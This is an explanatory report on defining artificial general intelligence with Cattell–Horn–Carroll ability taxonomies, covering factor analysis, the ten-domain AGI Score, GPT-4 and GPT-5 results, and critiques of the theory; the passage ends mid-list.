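# Defining AGI by human ability taxonomies such as Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

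## What human ability taxonomies are and how they came to define AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the breadth of ability that people have, unlike a program that only plays chess or transcribes speech. Researchers have never agreed on how to tell when a system qualifies. Some propose using psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities with tests. Psychometricians have spent more than a century sorting human abilities into lists, or taxonomies. These researchers would test an AI system on each ability in a taxonomy and combine the results into a total score. The best-known proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. It divides those abilities into ten domains worth 10% each,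 and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a total of 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%.

The ten domains are based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchical classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from statistical analyses of test scores. What a figure like 57% can mean depends a good deal on how they built it.

### How test scores become a taxonomy

Psychologists build taxonomies of human ability from correlations between test scores. They give many people many different tests and calculate how closely the scores on each pair of tests go together. A correlation of 1 means that the score on one test perfectly predicts the score on the other, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children's marks in seemingly unrelated school subjects all correlated positively. Later researchers found the same pattern,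 which they call the positive manifold, in mental tests of nearly every kind. In one Scottish sample that took the WAIS-R, an intelligence battery for adults with eleven subtests, vocabulary correlated .72 with general information. The lowest correlation, between repeating digits and putting together cut-up objects, was still positive at .14.

The correlations are positive but vary in size, which lets psychologists sort the tests into groups. This table uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Two of the tests measure what people know. In the other two, people have to find a rule to work out which shape completes a grid or which number comes next.

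| | Vocabulary | General information | Shape grids | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | | | |
| General information | .64 | 1 | | |
| Shape grids | .36 | .36 | 1 | |
| Number series | .36 | .36 | .64 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains correlations among many test scores using a few unobserved variables, called factors. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the test depends on that factor. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on it.

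If one factor lies behind all four tests and each test loads .60 on it, the predicted correlation between any two tests is .60 × .60 = .36. This matches the four correlations between a knowledge test and a rule-finding test, but vocabulary and general information correlate at .64 in the table. To account for the remaining .28, the analyst adds a factor that only the two knowledge tests share, with loadings of about .53 (.53 × .53 is roughly .28). Adding a similar factor for the two rule-finding tests makes the model fit the whole table. Squaring a test's loading on a factor gives the share of the variation in people's scores that the factor accounts for. On every test here, the factor common to all four accounts for 36%, the factor common to the pair accounts for 28%, and the remaining 36% comes from whatever is peculiar to that test, including measurement error.

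The general factor, g, is common to all the tests and accounts for the positive correlations among human abilities. The factors below it are what CHC theory calls broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning or visual processing. With a larger set of tests, analysts can also separate narrow abilities within each broad one, such as induction within fluid reasoning. Factor analysis only groups the tests, and the analyst names each group by deciding what its tests have in common.

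A model without g fits the same table equally well. In this model, each test loads .80 on the factor for its own pair, and the two factors correlate at .56. The knowledge tests then correlate at .80 × .80 = .64, and a knowledge test correlates with a rule-finding test at .80 × .56 × .80, or .36 again. These four tests therefore cannot settle whether a general ability exists or the broad abilities merely tend to go together. Larger batteries let analysts compare the two models statistically, but two of the three psychologists CHC theory is named after still disagreed about whether a general ability exists.

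With real test data, the number of broad abilities in a taxonomy depends partly on the results and partly on the analyst's decisions. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) reports an analysis of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. Kevin McGrew, a psychometrician who knew the founders of the theory, began the work with John Carroll in 2003, a few weeks before Carroll died, and finished it in 2022. Loadings on g ran from .25 to .86, and 35 of the 46 tests loaded at .50 or higher. The first round of analysis gave nine factors below g and the second gave ten, including separate factors for speed on simple cognitive tasks and speed on school-type tasks. The two speed factors did not stay separate when McGrew fitted two other models to the same scores, so he merged them. According to McGrew, Carroll regarded factor analysis as a mixture of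 art and science.

Factor analysis identifies abilities only from differences between people. If everyone in a sample had an ability to exactly the same degree, that ability would produce no correlations between test scores, and the analysis could not detect it, however much people relied on it.

### From Cattell, Horn and Carroll to CHC theory

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, proposed in 1941 that there were two general factors rather than one. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill built up through learning. His student John Horn added other abilities, such as visual processing, auditory processing, fluency of recall and speed. By 1991 the list had nine or ten broad abilities, with no general factor above them.

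Carroll worked from existing data rather than proposing a theory and testing it. He spent more than a decade re-analysing over 460 data sets collected by other people, and published the result in 1993 as *Human Cognitive Abilities*. According to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a systematic review of research on African views of intelligence, these data sets had appeared between 1925 and 1987 and came from the United States, England, Canada and sixteen other countries. Carroll arranged the abilities he found into three levels, which he called strata. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, reports more than 70 specific abilities at the bottom, eight broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. Horn rejected the top level but still compared the book to Mendeleev's periodic table.

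A commercial test brought the two schemes together. In March 1986 Carroll and Horn met in Dallas with Richard Woodcock, a test author who was revising the Woodcock–Johnson battery. The revised battery became the first individually administered one to follow the Cattell–Horn list. Carroll's book then endorsed that list as the best-founded account available, and test authors took this as a sign that the two schemes agreed on the broad abilities. According to McGrew, Woodcock negotiated the label "Cattell–Horn–Carroll" with Horn and Carroll in 1999, because people working on two overlapping tests at the same publisher needed a convenient name for the model behind both. McGrew likens the result to an arranged marriage. No journal article ever announced that Cattell, Horn and Carroll had reconciled their theories, and both Horn and Carroll soon became annoyed that readers assumed they had.

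Horn and Carroll still disagreed about g. Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological about how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, though he also conceded in print that it might be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. Critics have gone further and questioned the evidence for the structure itself, but the more practical difficulty for defining AGI is that the number of broad abilities varies between versions, so a definition based on CHC theory has to specify which version it follows. Carroll had eight broad abilities. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, a psychological study that uses the model, describes nine, with over 100 narrow abilities beneath them. *A minimal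 dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier table of McGrew's with sixteen, including smell, touch and bodily movement.

None of this has hurt the theory's standing among test designers. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which argues for applying the theory to machines, notes that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the CHC approach over the past three decades. A psychologist gives one child or adult a battery of short tests, which produces an overall score and separate scores for several broad abilities. A school psychologist may use the separate scores to work out why a pupil struggles with reading when other abilities are sound. CHC theory has also influenced American death-penalty cases, where a finding of intellectual disability can rule out execution.

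These scores get their meaning from a norm, the distribution of scores in a reference population. The third Woodcock–Johnson battery was normed on 8,818 people from age 2 to over 90, matched to the 2000 United States census on region, sex, race, education, occupation and other characteristics. An IQ of 100 is the average for people of the same age and doesn't correspond to any particular proportion of correct answers. AGI definitions borrow from this kind of testing but score differently. A total of 57% measures how much of a fixed list of requirements a system met, rather than where it would stand in a population.

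### From a list of abilities to a score

More than one group has proposed applying human ability taxonomies to machines. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter in an OECD volume on AI and skills, reviewed the main psychometric frameworks for this purpose and focused most on the level with about nine abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) bases its own taxonomy on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and acknowledges that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems. *A Definition of AGI*, which McGrew co-authored, has the closest connection to the CHC tradition.

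The arithmetic is usually a weighted sum. The evaluator divides general intelligence into n domains, gives the system a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 in each, and multiplies each score by a domain weight wᵢ, the share of the total that the domain can contribute:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

With ten equally weighted domains, each weight wᵢ is 0.1, and only a system with full marks in all ten reaches 100%. Evaluators can split a CHC broad ability into two domains, merge two abilities into one domain, or leave an ability out.

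A hypothetical system scores 90% on knowledge, 60% on reasoning and 0% on long-term memory. With equal weights, its total is 50%. Calculating that total requires six choices: which taxonomy to use, whether to apply it to machines, which humans to compare against, how to weight the scores, how many categories to include and how to combine the scores. Most of these choices can change the total even if the system stays the same.

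The taxonomy determines which abilities are on the list. If bodily movement were added as a fourth domain, a text-based system would score 0 on it, and its total would fall to 37.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. That choice is defensible, but it does not come from CHC theory, since McGrew's list of sixteen abilities includes both.

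The next choice is to give machines tests designed for people. A psychologist who compares two groups of people needs measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing on the same scale in both groups. An AI evaluator who reads a test score as evidence of the human ability needs something similar between people and machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions and calls this family "psychometric parity", warns that standardised testing procedures make a result reproducible without showing that it means the same thing for an artificial system. The effect of this choice is the hardest to quantify. If the reasoning test does not measure reasoning in the invented system, the .60 is a score for something else, rather than a slightly inaccurate score for reasoning.

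The human reference point determines what counts as full marks. Suppose the system solves 30 puzzles, the typical adult solves 40 and a well-educated adult solves 50. The system's reasoning score is .60 against the well-educated adult, as above, but .75 against the typical adult, which raises the total to 55% if the other two scores don't change.

The choice of weights changes the score more. An evaluator who considers knowledge the most important domain might set weights of .5 for knowledge, .3 for reasoning and .2 for memory, and would report 63%. Swapping the weights for knowledge and memory would lower the score to 36%.

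The number of domains is a separate choice that affects the overall score even when every domain has equal weight. If knowledge, one of three domains, is split into facts and language and the system scores .90 on both, its overall score rises from 50% to 60%, because its strength in knowledge now counts twice.

Finally, a combining rule turns the domain scores into one overall score. A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, allows far less compensation, and it gives the invented system 0% because its memory score is 0. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes replacing the plain average because, in people, a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs the whole.

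The same three test results can support several totals from 0% to 63%, each of which someone could defend in good faith. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that proponents have to disclose their discretionary choices, even though the psychologists behind the underlying theory never had AI in mind.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

People have argued over what counts as AGI for as long as the term has existed. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how its meaning has narrowed. The term first covered any task a human could do, including making coffee and repairing a car. When robotics fell behind computing, most of the field narrowed it to tasks a person could do at a computer, and some later narrowed it again to most of the economically valuable ones.

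The meaning of AGI has drifted in another way too. In the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the language models, a case he had made with Peter Norvig in 2023. Other researchers in the article deny that today's systems are general at all. Because "AGI" covers both generality and intelligence, people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

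The dispute became much more public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reproduces an account of the briefing from The New Stack, in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether he was making a formal declaration, he calls it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

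OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that the model met this definition. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term". After the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

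The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, found that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, test or threshold in their statements. It added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and listed psychometric testing as one of many proposals, along with Turing's imitation game and a test in which a robot makes coffee.

The most discussed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, its reason is that closed, rule-bound puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the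 real world.

A definition built on a taxonomy requires a different kind of evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues list the tasks and set the threshold at 100%. Success at novel puzzles counts towards reasoning, one of their ten domains, but doesn't make up for an inability to remember last week's conversation. The amount of paid work a system could take over doesn't count, because they set out to define human-level AI and leave economic measures to others.

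## The ten-domain AGI Score, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues measure a system against a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. The ten domains cover the range, and the tests in each domain have pass marks that set the level. Each domain is worth ten percentage points. Every test a system passes adds a fixed amount to its score, usually one or two percentage points, and a system that passes them all scores 100% and counts as AGI.

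### From broad abilities to domains

An appendix to the definition names the CHC broad abilities closest to each domain.

| Domain | Closest CHC broad abilities | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge, domain-specific knowledge | Merged |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | Kept |
| Mathematical ability | Quantitative knowledge | Renamed |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning | Renamed |
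| Working memory | Working memory capacity | Kept |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage | Kept |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency | Renamed, and widened to include hallucination |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | Kept, and widened to include making images and videos |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | Kept, and widened to include the system's own voice |
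| Speed | Processing speed, reaction and decision speed, partly psychomotor speed | Merged |

Four of the sixteen broad abilities on McGrew's older list have no matching domain: smell, touch, kinesthetic ability (sensing the position and movement of one's body) and psychomotor ability (moving with skill). *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which maps that list onto the ten domains, counts six exclusions because it also leaves out domain-specific knowledge and psychomotor speed. Hendrycks and colleagues' notes put the first under general knowledge and the second partly under speed.

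The other twelve abilities become ten domains. Two kinds of knowledge merge into one domain, three kinds of speed merge into another, and long-term memory, a single ability on the older list, splits into two. Hendrycks and colleagues took this split from a version of CHC theory that treats storage and retrieval as separate broad abilities. As a result, long-term memory counts for 20 points, while the three kinds of speed together count for 10.

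The individual tests match CHC theory less closely than the ten domains do. Most have a note naming a narrow CHC ability, such as induction or reading comprehension, but tests worth roughly a fifth of the points do not. These include theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), planning, the quality of a synthetic voice, and hallucination, which is a model's tendency to state invented facts. Some would fit easily under a narrow ability. A history test, for example, plainly measures knowledge. Others are included because the system being tested is a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that an AI system makes a picture by direct computation, whereas a person either imagines it or draws it with tools, but they still include image generation as a proxy for imagination.

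The notes list the narrow ability of general sequential reasoning, or following premises to a conclusion, under both mathematics and deduction, so a system that is good at it can earn points in two domains. Hendrycks and colleagues accept such overlaps because hardly any complex task uses only one ability. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory.

### How a domain's ten points are divided

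On-the-spot reasoning has five parts.

| Part | Points | Main requirement | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on a set of logic puzzles, the human level | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | A high percentile among people on Raven's Progressive Matrices | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Human-level accuracy on two benchmarks about what characters know and believe | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90% on two planning benchmarks, one of them about scheduling | 0 | 1 |
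| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning | 0 | 0 |

Induction is worth the most, at four points. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a person works out which shape completes a grid. They give the system both sets as pictures and as verbal descriptions, and for each form they average its percentile among people over the two sets. The system gets no points for an average below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points at the 90th or above. Moving from the 89th to the 90th percentile on both forms therefore raises the score from two points to four.

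GPT-5 got two. That published score could mean that it reached the top tenth of people on one form and fell below average on the other, or that it was moderately above average on both.

Speed has ten tests worth one point each. Five measure how fast a system can search a text or picture for a target, compare items side by side, read, write and do simple arithmetic. The other five cover reacting to a single signal, choosing between several signals, spotting a small difference, judging which of two things is larger or comes first, and moving a real or virtual mouse pointer. A system passes a test if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and time spent "thinking" before an easy answer counts against it. A model that reads a book-length text in seconds earns the same single point for reading speed as one that barely keeps up with a human reader.

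Several domains have scoring rules of their own:

- In science, a system needs the top grade on the American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school pupils take for university credit. One subject out of physics, chemistry and biology earns one point, and two subjects earn the full two. A third adds nothing.
- In mathematics, each of the five branches gives one point for rudimentary skill and one for proficiency. Proficient algebra means school competition problems, and proficient calculus stops at functions of several variables.
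- In visual perception, a system gets two points for being good at any one of five tasks, such as captioning a picture, and four for being good at all five. On the wording of that rule, a system that manages four of the tasks gets no more than a system that manages one.
- In speech recognition, two points require an error rate below 5.83% on clean recordings, and two more require a rate below 12.69% on harder ones. Both figures are human error rates.
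- For avoiding hallucination, worth four points, a system answering factual questions without a search tool must hallucinate less than 5% of the time. The rule has no intermediate step, so a rate of 6% earns as little as a rate of 60%.

Because of these rules, a domain score counts the pass marks a system has cleared and ignores the margin by which it cleared or missed each one. A small improvement can add four points if it brings the hallucination rate below 5%, while even a large improvement in mathematics adds nothing once a system has all ten points. The pass marks also correspond to different levels of human performance, from average speed to the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices.

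Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to avoid assuming that any one ability matters most in a machine. They explain less about the weights within each domain. They give visual working memory four points, and working memory for text and sound two each, because other domains already test some memory for text and sound. But they give no comparable reason for making speech recognition worth as much as induction, or moving a pointer worth as much as planning. An evaluator could keep the ten domains equal and still change a total score by redistributing the points within them.

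### Grading by hand

The AGI definition is a list of tasks, with no fixed set of questions and no program to calculate the score. Anyone can test a system on the tasks, decide which ones it can do and add up the points. The appendix gives sample questions for most of the tasks and names public benchmarks with pass marks for many of them.

For some tasks, passing a benchmark is necessary but not enough to earn credit. To get credit for judging whether a video is physically plausible, a system must score above 85% on a benchmark of intuitive physics, and the grader may still decide that it cannot do the task in general. For other tasks, a benchmark result is enough if the system has not memorised the answers and still does well when the tester changes the questions slightly. For example, a score above 95% on a set of arithmetic word problems earns both points for arithmetic.

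Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable case for using task descriptions instead of a fixed benchmark. A fixed benchmark usually covers only part of the ability it is named after, and companies can train their models on very similar questions. A grader with only a task description can write new questions or switch to a better benchmark when one appears, so the definition should outlast any particular dataset.

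The drawback is that two careful people can arrive at different totals for the same system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this, and say that graders could publish their own estimates and readers can judge whether a grader was reasonable. But they don't report how closely graders agree or give a margin of error for the 27% or the 57%.

Some points leave a lot to the grader's opinion. Two of them depend on whether the system's speech sounds natural or robotic. GPT-5 received two of the three points for voice, and a grader who found it robotic could take both away and report 55%. Outsiders can't rerun the test behind the four induction points because the Raven's puzzles are private, which stops companies from training on them. Another grader would have to find substitute puzzles with their own human percentiles.

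Memory storage leaves more room for disagreement. The grader presents some information, then starts a new session and asks about it, in most cases after "48 hours' worth of experiences". The system might have to recall the names of cartoon aliens, recount the plot of a 3,000-word story, apply a cipher it was taught by name or repeat a limerick word for word. It isn't obvious how much experience counts as two days' worth for a program that may handle thousands of conversations at once or sit idle between them.

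The rules also forbid external tools, such as internet search, but don't specify whether this covers notes that a product saves from one chat and loads into the next. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not accept such notes as memory, since they regard fetching facts from a database as a workaround. A more lenient grader could award several of the ten points for them.

The freedom to change tests also affects comparisons over time. If a grader in 2027 uses harder questions than a grader in 2025 did, a rise of five points may understate how much the models improved, while easier questions could overstate it. A comparison between two models is most reliable when the same people grade both at the same time with the same questions.

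### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The last column shows how many of the available points GPT-5 received for each part of a domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Common sense 2/2, science 2/2, social science 2/2, history 2/2, culture 1/2 |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Letters and words 1/1, reading 3/3, writing 3/3, English usage 3/3 |
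| Mathematical ability | 4% | 10% | Arithmetic 2/2, algebra 2/2, geometry 2/2, probability 2/2, calculus 2/2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Deduction 2/2, induction 2/4, theory of mind 2/2, planning 1/1, adaptation 0/1 |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Text 2/2, sound 0/2, vision 1/4, combinations of these 1/2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Associations 0/4, meaning 0/3, exact wording or layout 0/3 |
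| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Fluency 4/6, avoiding hallucination 0/4 |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Perception 2/4, generation 2/3, reasoning 0/2, scanning 0/1 |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds 0/1, speech recognition 4/4, voice 2/3, rhythm 0/1, music 0/1 |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Reading 1/1, writing 1/1, arithmetic 1/1, the other seven tests 0/7 |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

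This profile is jagged, with very high scores in some domains and very low ones in others. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the domains where training on huge amounts of text helps most. It scores zero for storing new memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious bottleneck. Of the 43 points it lacks, 22 are in the three memory domains and seven are in speed.

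The 30-point gap between the two models partly reflects GPT-5's ability to handle images and sound. GPT-4, as Hendrycks and colleagues scored it, could not take in or produce either. This put 30 of the 100 available points out of its reach: all 20 for vision and hearing, eight of the ten for working memory, and the two for solving Raven's puzzles as pictures. A text-only system therefore can't score above 70%, however well it reasons. At least 12 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from tests that require images or sound. It also gained seven points in reasoning, six in mathematics, four in reading and writing, and one in general knowledge.

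CHC theory counts seeing and hearing among the broad abilities, so giving points for them is consistent with the theory. But the rise in the overall score from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 does not mean that GPT-5 reasons twice as well. The reasoning score rose from zero to seven, and GPT-4's zero means only that it missed every pass mark.

Some improvements are scored in a different domain from the one a reader would expect. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get full marks for textual working memory because the test uses short lists that GPT-4 could already handle. GPT-5 can keep track of much longer documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues count this improvement under reading.

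The speed score also depends on how the tester runs the system. *A Definition of AGI* reports results for GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode and notes that it often takes a long time to answer in "thinking" mode. GPT-5 was also slow with images and sound, which several of the speed tests require. It scored the same three points as GPT-4, for reading, writing and arithmetic.

The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, originally gave GPT-5's total as 58% when it announced the definition in *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. The paper's summary and score table now give 57%, which matches the sum of the ten domain scores, but one passage in the discussion still has 58%. The newsletter printed only the total and the current paper does not explain the correction, so neither shows which domain lost the point. Many of the tests are worth exactly one point, so a changed verdict on a single test could account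 for it.

### The published caveats and the missing later scores

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally but say that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can hide a critical failure. In their example, a system scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, so it would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile along with the total.

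That recommendation matters because the same total can describe very different systems. A model with six points in seven of the domains and five in the other three would score 57%, the same as GPT-5. It would know less than GPT-5 and be worse at mathematics, but it could retain some new information from one day to the next.

Adding up the domain scores also fits awkwardly with how Hendrycks and colleagues describe intelligence. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its overall power, but a system that scores zero in one domain can still get 90 out of 100.

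"A Definition of AGI" also mentions narrower problems. The sample questions are in English and lean towards American culture, and the knowledge tests cover only some subjects. A score of 100% would mean mastering everything tested, which is more than a university degree guarantees.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. They listed five barriers: abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, memory for spatial navigation, hallucination and continual learning. As of August 2026, they still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's page. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, dated September 2026, still used GPT-5's profile to represent a frontier model.

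The 57% is therefore a 2025 model's score, and it can't settle whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A later model could add only one point to GPT-5's total through better knowledge, writing and mathematics, even if it proved theorems that no mathematician had proved. The other 42 points would have to come from reasoning, memory, perception and speed.

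## Why Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory rather than another taxonomy

Psychologists have proposed several taxonomies of human abilities, and an AGI definition based on a different one would have given GPT-5 a different total score. Hendrycks and colleagues chose CHC theory because they consider it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They refer readers to discussions of its strengths and limits, including one by Canivez and Youngstrom from 2019, but don't answer the theory's critics themselves.

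### The case for CHC theory

CHC theory draws on an unusually wide range of data. Factor analysis can only find abilities that somebody has tested, so a taxonomy drawn from one battery with no listening tests, for example, will have no auditory factor. Carroll's 460 data sets reduced the risk of such gaps because they came from many different tests. McGrew also cites a more recent analysis of six intelligence batteries, covering more than 3,900 people, which supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests.

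CHC theory has a practical advantage because it is popular with test designers. According to McGrew, psychologists used to interpret intelligence tests with ad hoc statistical reasoning, or by applying older theories to tests that weren't based on them. Most major test batteries now follow CHC theory, so someone evaluating an AI can pick an ability from the theory's list and usually find an existing test of it, with instructions and human scores for comparison.

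Some broad abilities have more tests than others, though. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* reports that test authors commonly measure seven of about ten broad abilities: knowledge, fluid reasoning, short-term memory, speed, hearing, vision and long-term memory. The seven don't include reading, writing or mathematics, but school exams cover those well.

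Hendrycks and colleagues also want narrow tests because they worry that a system could use a strength to get around a weakness on a more general task. For example, a model that answers questions about a famous novel may be relying on its training data rather than remembering the copy it has just read. Testing the model on a new story prevents this.

### Whether the broad abilities replicate

The Woodcock–Johnson battery is a weak point in the evidence for CHC theory. Its developers chose its tests using the Cattell–Horn list, and later CHC theory, and researchers then used scores on those tests as evidence for the theory. Someone who writes several tests of auditory processing will probably find an auditory factor. McGrew, who worked on several editions of the battery, accepts this criticism for the theory's early years. He calls it moot today, because the theory now belongs to the whole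 field and studies of other batteries have supported it.

The studies of other batteries are the stronger part of this reply, since wider ownership doesn't make a theory more accurate. But those studies are less independent of CHC than they seem, because if publishers revised nearly every major battery along CHC lines, most current batteries will tend to reproduce its structure.

McGill and Dombrowski (2019) report that a growing body of independent research questions how well many modern tests match the CHC model. They also note that publishers keep adding scores and that the model has been modified numerous times since 1997. If a test battery gives separate scores for fluid reasoning and visual processing, but an independent analyst finds only one factor behind both sets of tests, the two scores partly repeat each other. An AGI definition that gave ten points to each would then count one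 ability twice.

Even analyses by the theory's supporters don't place every test consistently. Carroll analysed 29 tests from one edition of the Woodcock–Johnson battery, and he and McGrew later analysed 46 tests from the next edition. Eight broad factors matched well across the two analyses. But the tests of recognising pictures and identifying incomplete drawings loaded on visual processing in the first analysis (.26 and .47) and on long-term learning in the second (.23 and .16).

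McGrew suggests that the later battery had stronger tests of spatial ability, such as mentally rotating blocks. These would have shifted the visual factor towards spatial tasks and away from the two picture tests. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the boundary of a broad ability depends partly on which other tests people happened to take.

### What a broad score adds once g is removed

In *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) describe a group of researchers around Canivez who accept g but want psychologists to stop interpreting scores for the broad abilities below it. The group argues that psychologists can't measure these abilities reliably in individuals, and that the scores add very little to an overall IQ.

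In the invented table of four tests at the beginning of this report, g accounts for 44% of the differences between people on the combined score for the two knowledge tests, and the knowledge factor accounts for 34%. The rest is specific to the individual tests. If both tests instead loaded .80 on g and only .25 on the knowledge factor, g would account for 75% of the differences and the knowledge factor for 7%. A psychologist who took a low combined score as a sign of a specific weakness in knowledge would then mostly be measuring g.

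Some of the loadings in McGrew's 46-test analysis are about this low:

- Four tests of fluid reasoning loaded at least .70 on g, so g accounted for at least 49% of the differences between people on each.
- The test that best represented fluid reasoning, in which people infer a rule from examples, loaded .54 on the fluid reasoning factor, which is 29% of the differences.
- A deduction test loaded only .18 on that factor, or 3%.
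- Naming pictures loaded .65 on the knowledge factor, or 42%, while general information loaded .34, or 12%.

Defenders of broad scores object to the statistical model behind this criticism. Canivez's group uses a bifactor model, in which every test score depends directly on g and separately on a broad ability. McGrew and colleagues argue that this model assumes from the start that g dominates and treats the broad abilities as what remains after g is accounted for. They point to research by Keith, Reynolds and others using a hierarchical model, in which g influences the broad abilities, which in turn influence test scores. In those studies, some broad abilities helped predict achievement in particular school subjects after the researchers accounted for g.

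Changing the model doesn't remove the difficulty. McGrew's main analysis used a bifactor model, and he also fitted a hierarchical model to the same scores. In the hierarchical model, six of the broad abilities loaded between .83 and .89 on g, which left 21% to 31% of the variation in each for something other than g. That is enough to matter in research on large groups, but it is less clear that a short test can detect it in one child. McGrew and colleagues concede that critics have raised valid questions about how stable a person's ability profile is over time and whether teaching matched to that profile works.

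This objection is weaker for AI systems. Broad scores add little to an IQ score because people's abilities tend to rise and fall together, but GPT-5's jagged profile shows that its abilities do not. Broad scores can therefore be informative about an AI system, provided that categories based on differences between people also apply to machines.

### Abilities without a general factor

McGrew used the 46 tests to compare three models. Carroll's has g at the top, Horn's doesn't, and a third, associated with Gustafsson and colleagues, treats fluid reasoning as nearly the same thing as g.

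McGrew concludes that the results favour Carroll. Fluid reasoning loaded .83 on the general factor (g), lower than the .89 for knowledge, so fluid reasoning and g did not look identical. However, the six-battery analysis he cites in support of CHC theory could not distinguish the two. If they are the same, a definition with ten equal domains treats g as just one of the ten.

McGrew separates psychometric g, the factor that accounts for most of what a set of tests has in common, from theoretical g, the unidentified brain mechanism that might produce it. Researchers often confuse the two, but a large psychometric g does not show that the brain has a general ability.

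Several newer theories explain why test scores correlate without assuming a general ability:

- According to process overlap theory, each test uses several mental processes, and some of them, such as controlling attention, are needed for many different tests. Scores correlate because the tests share processes.
- According to mutualism, abilities help each other to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow harder arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of new words. The abilities become correlated even if they started out separate.

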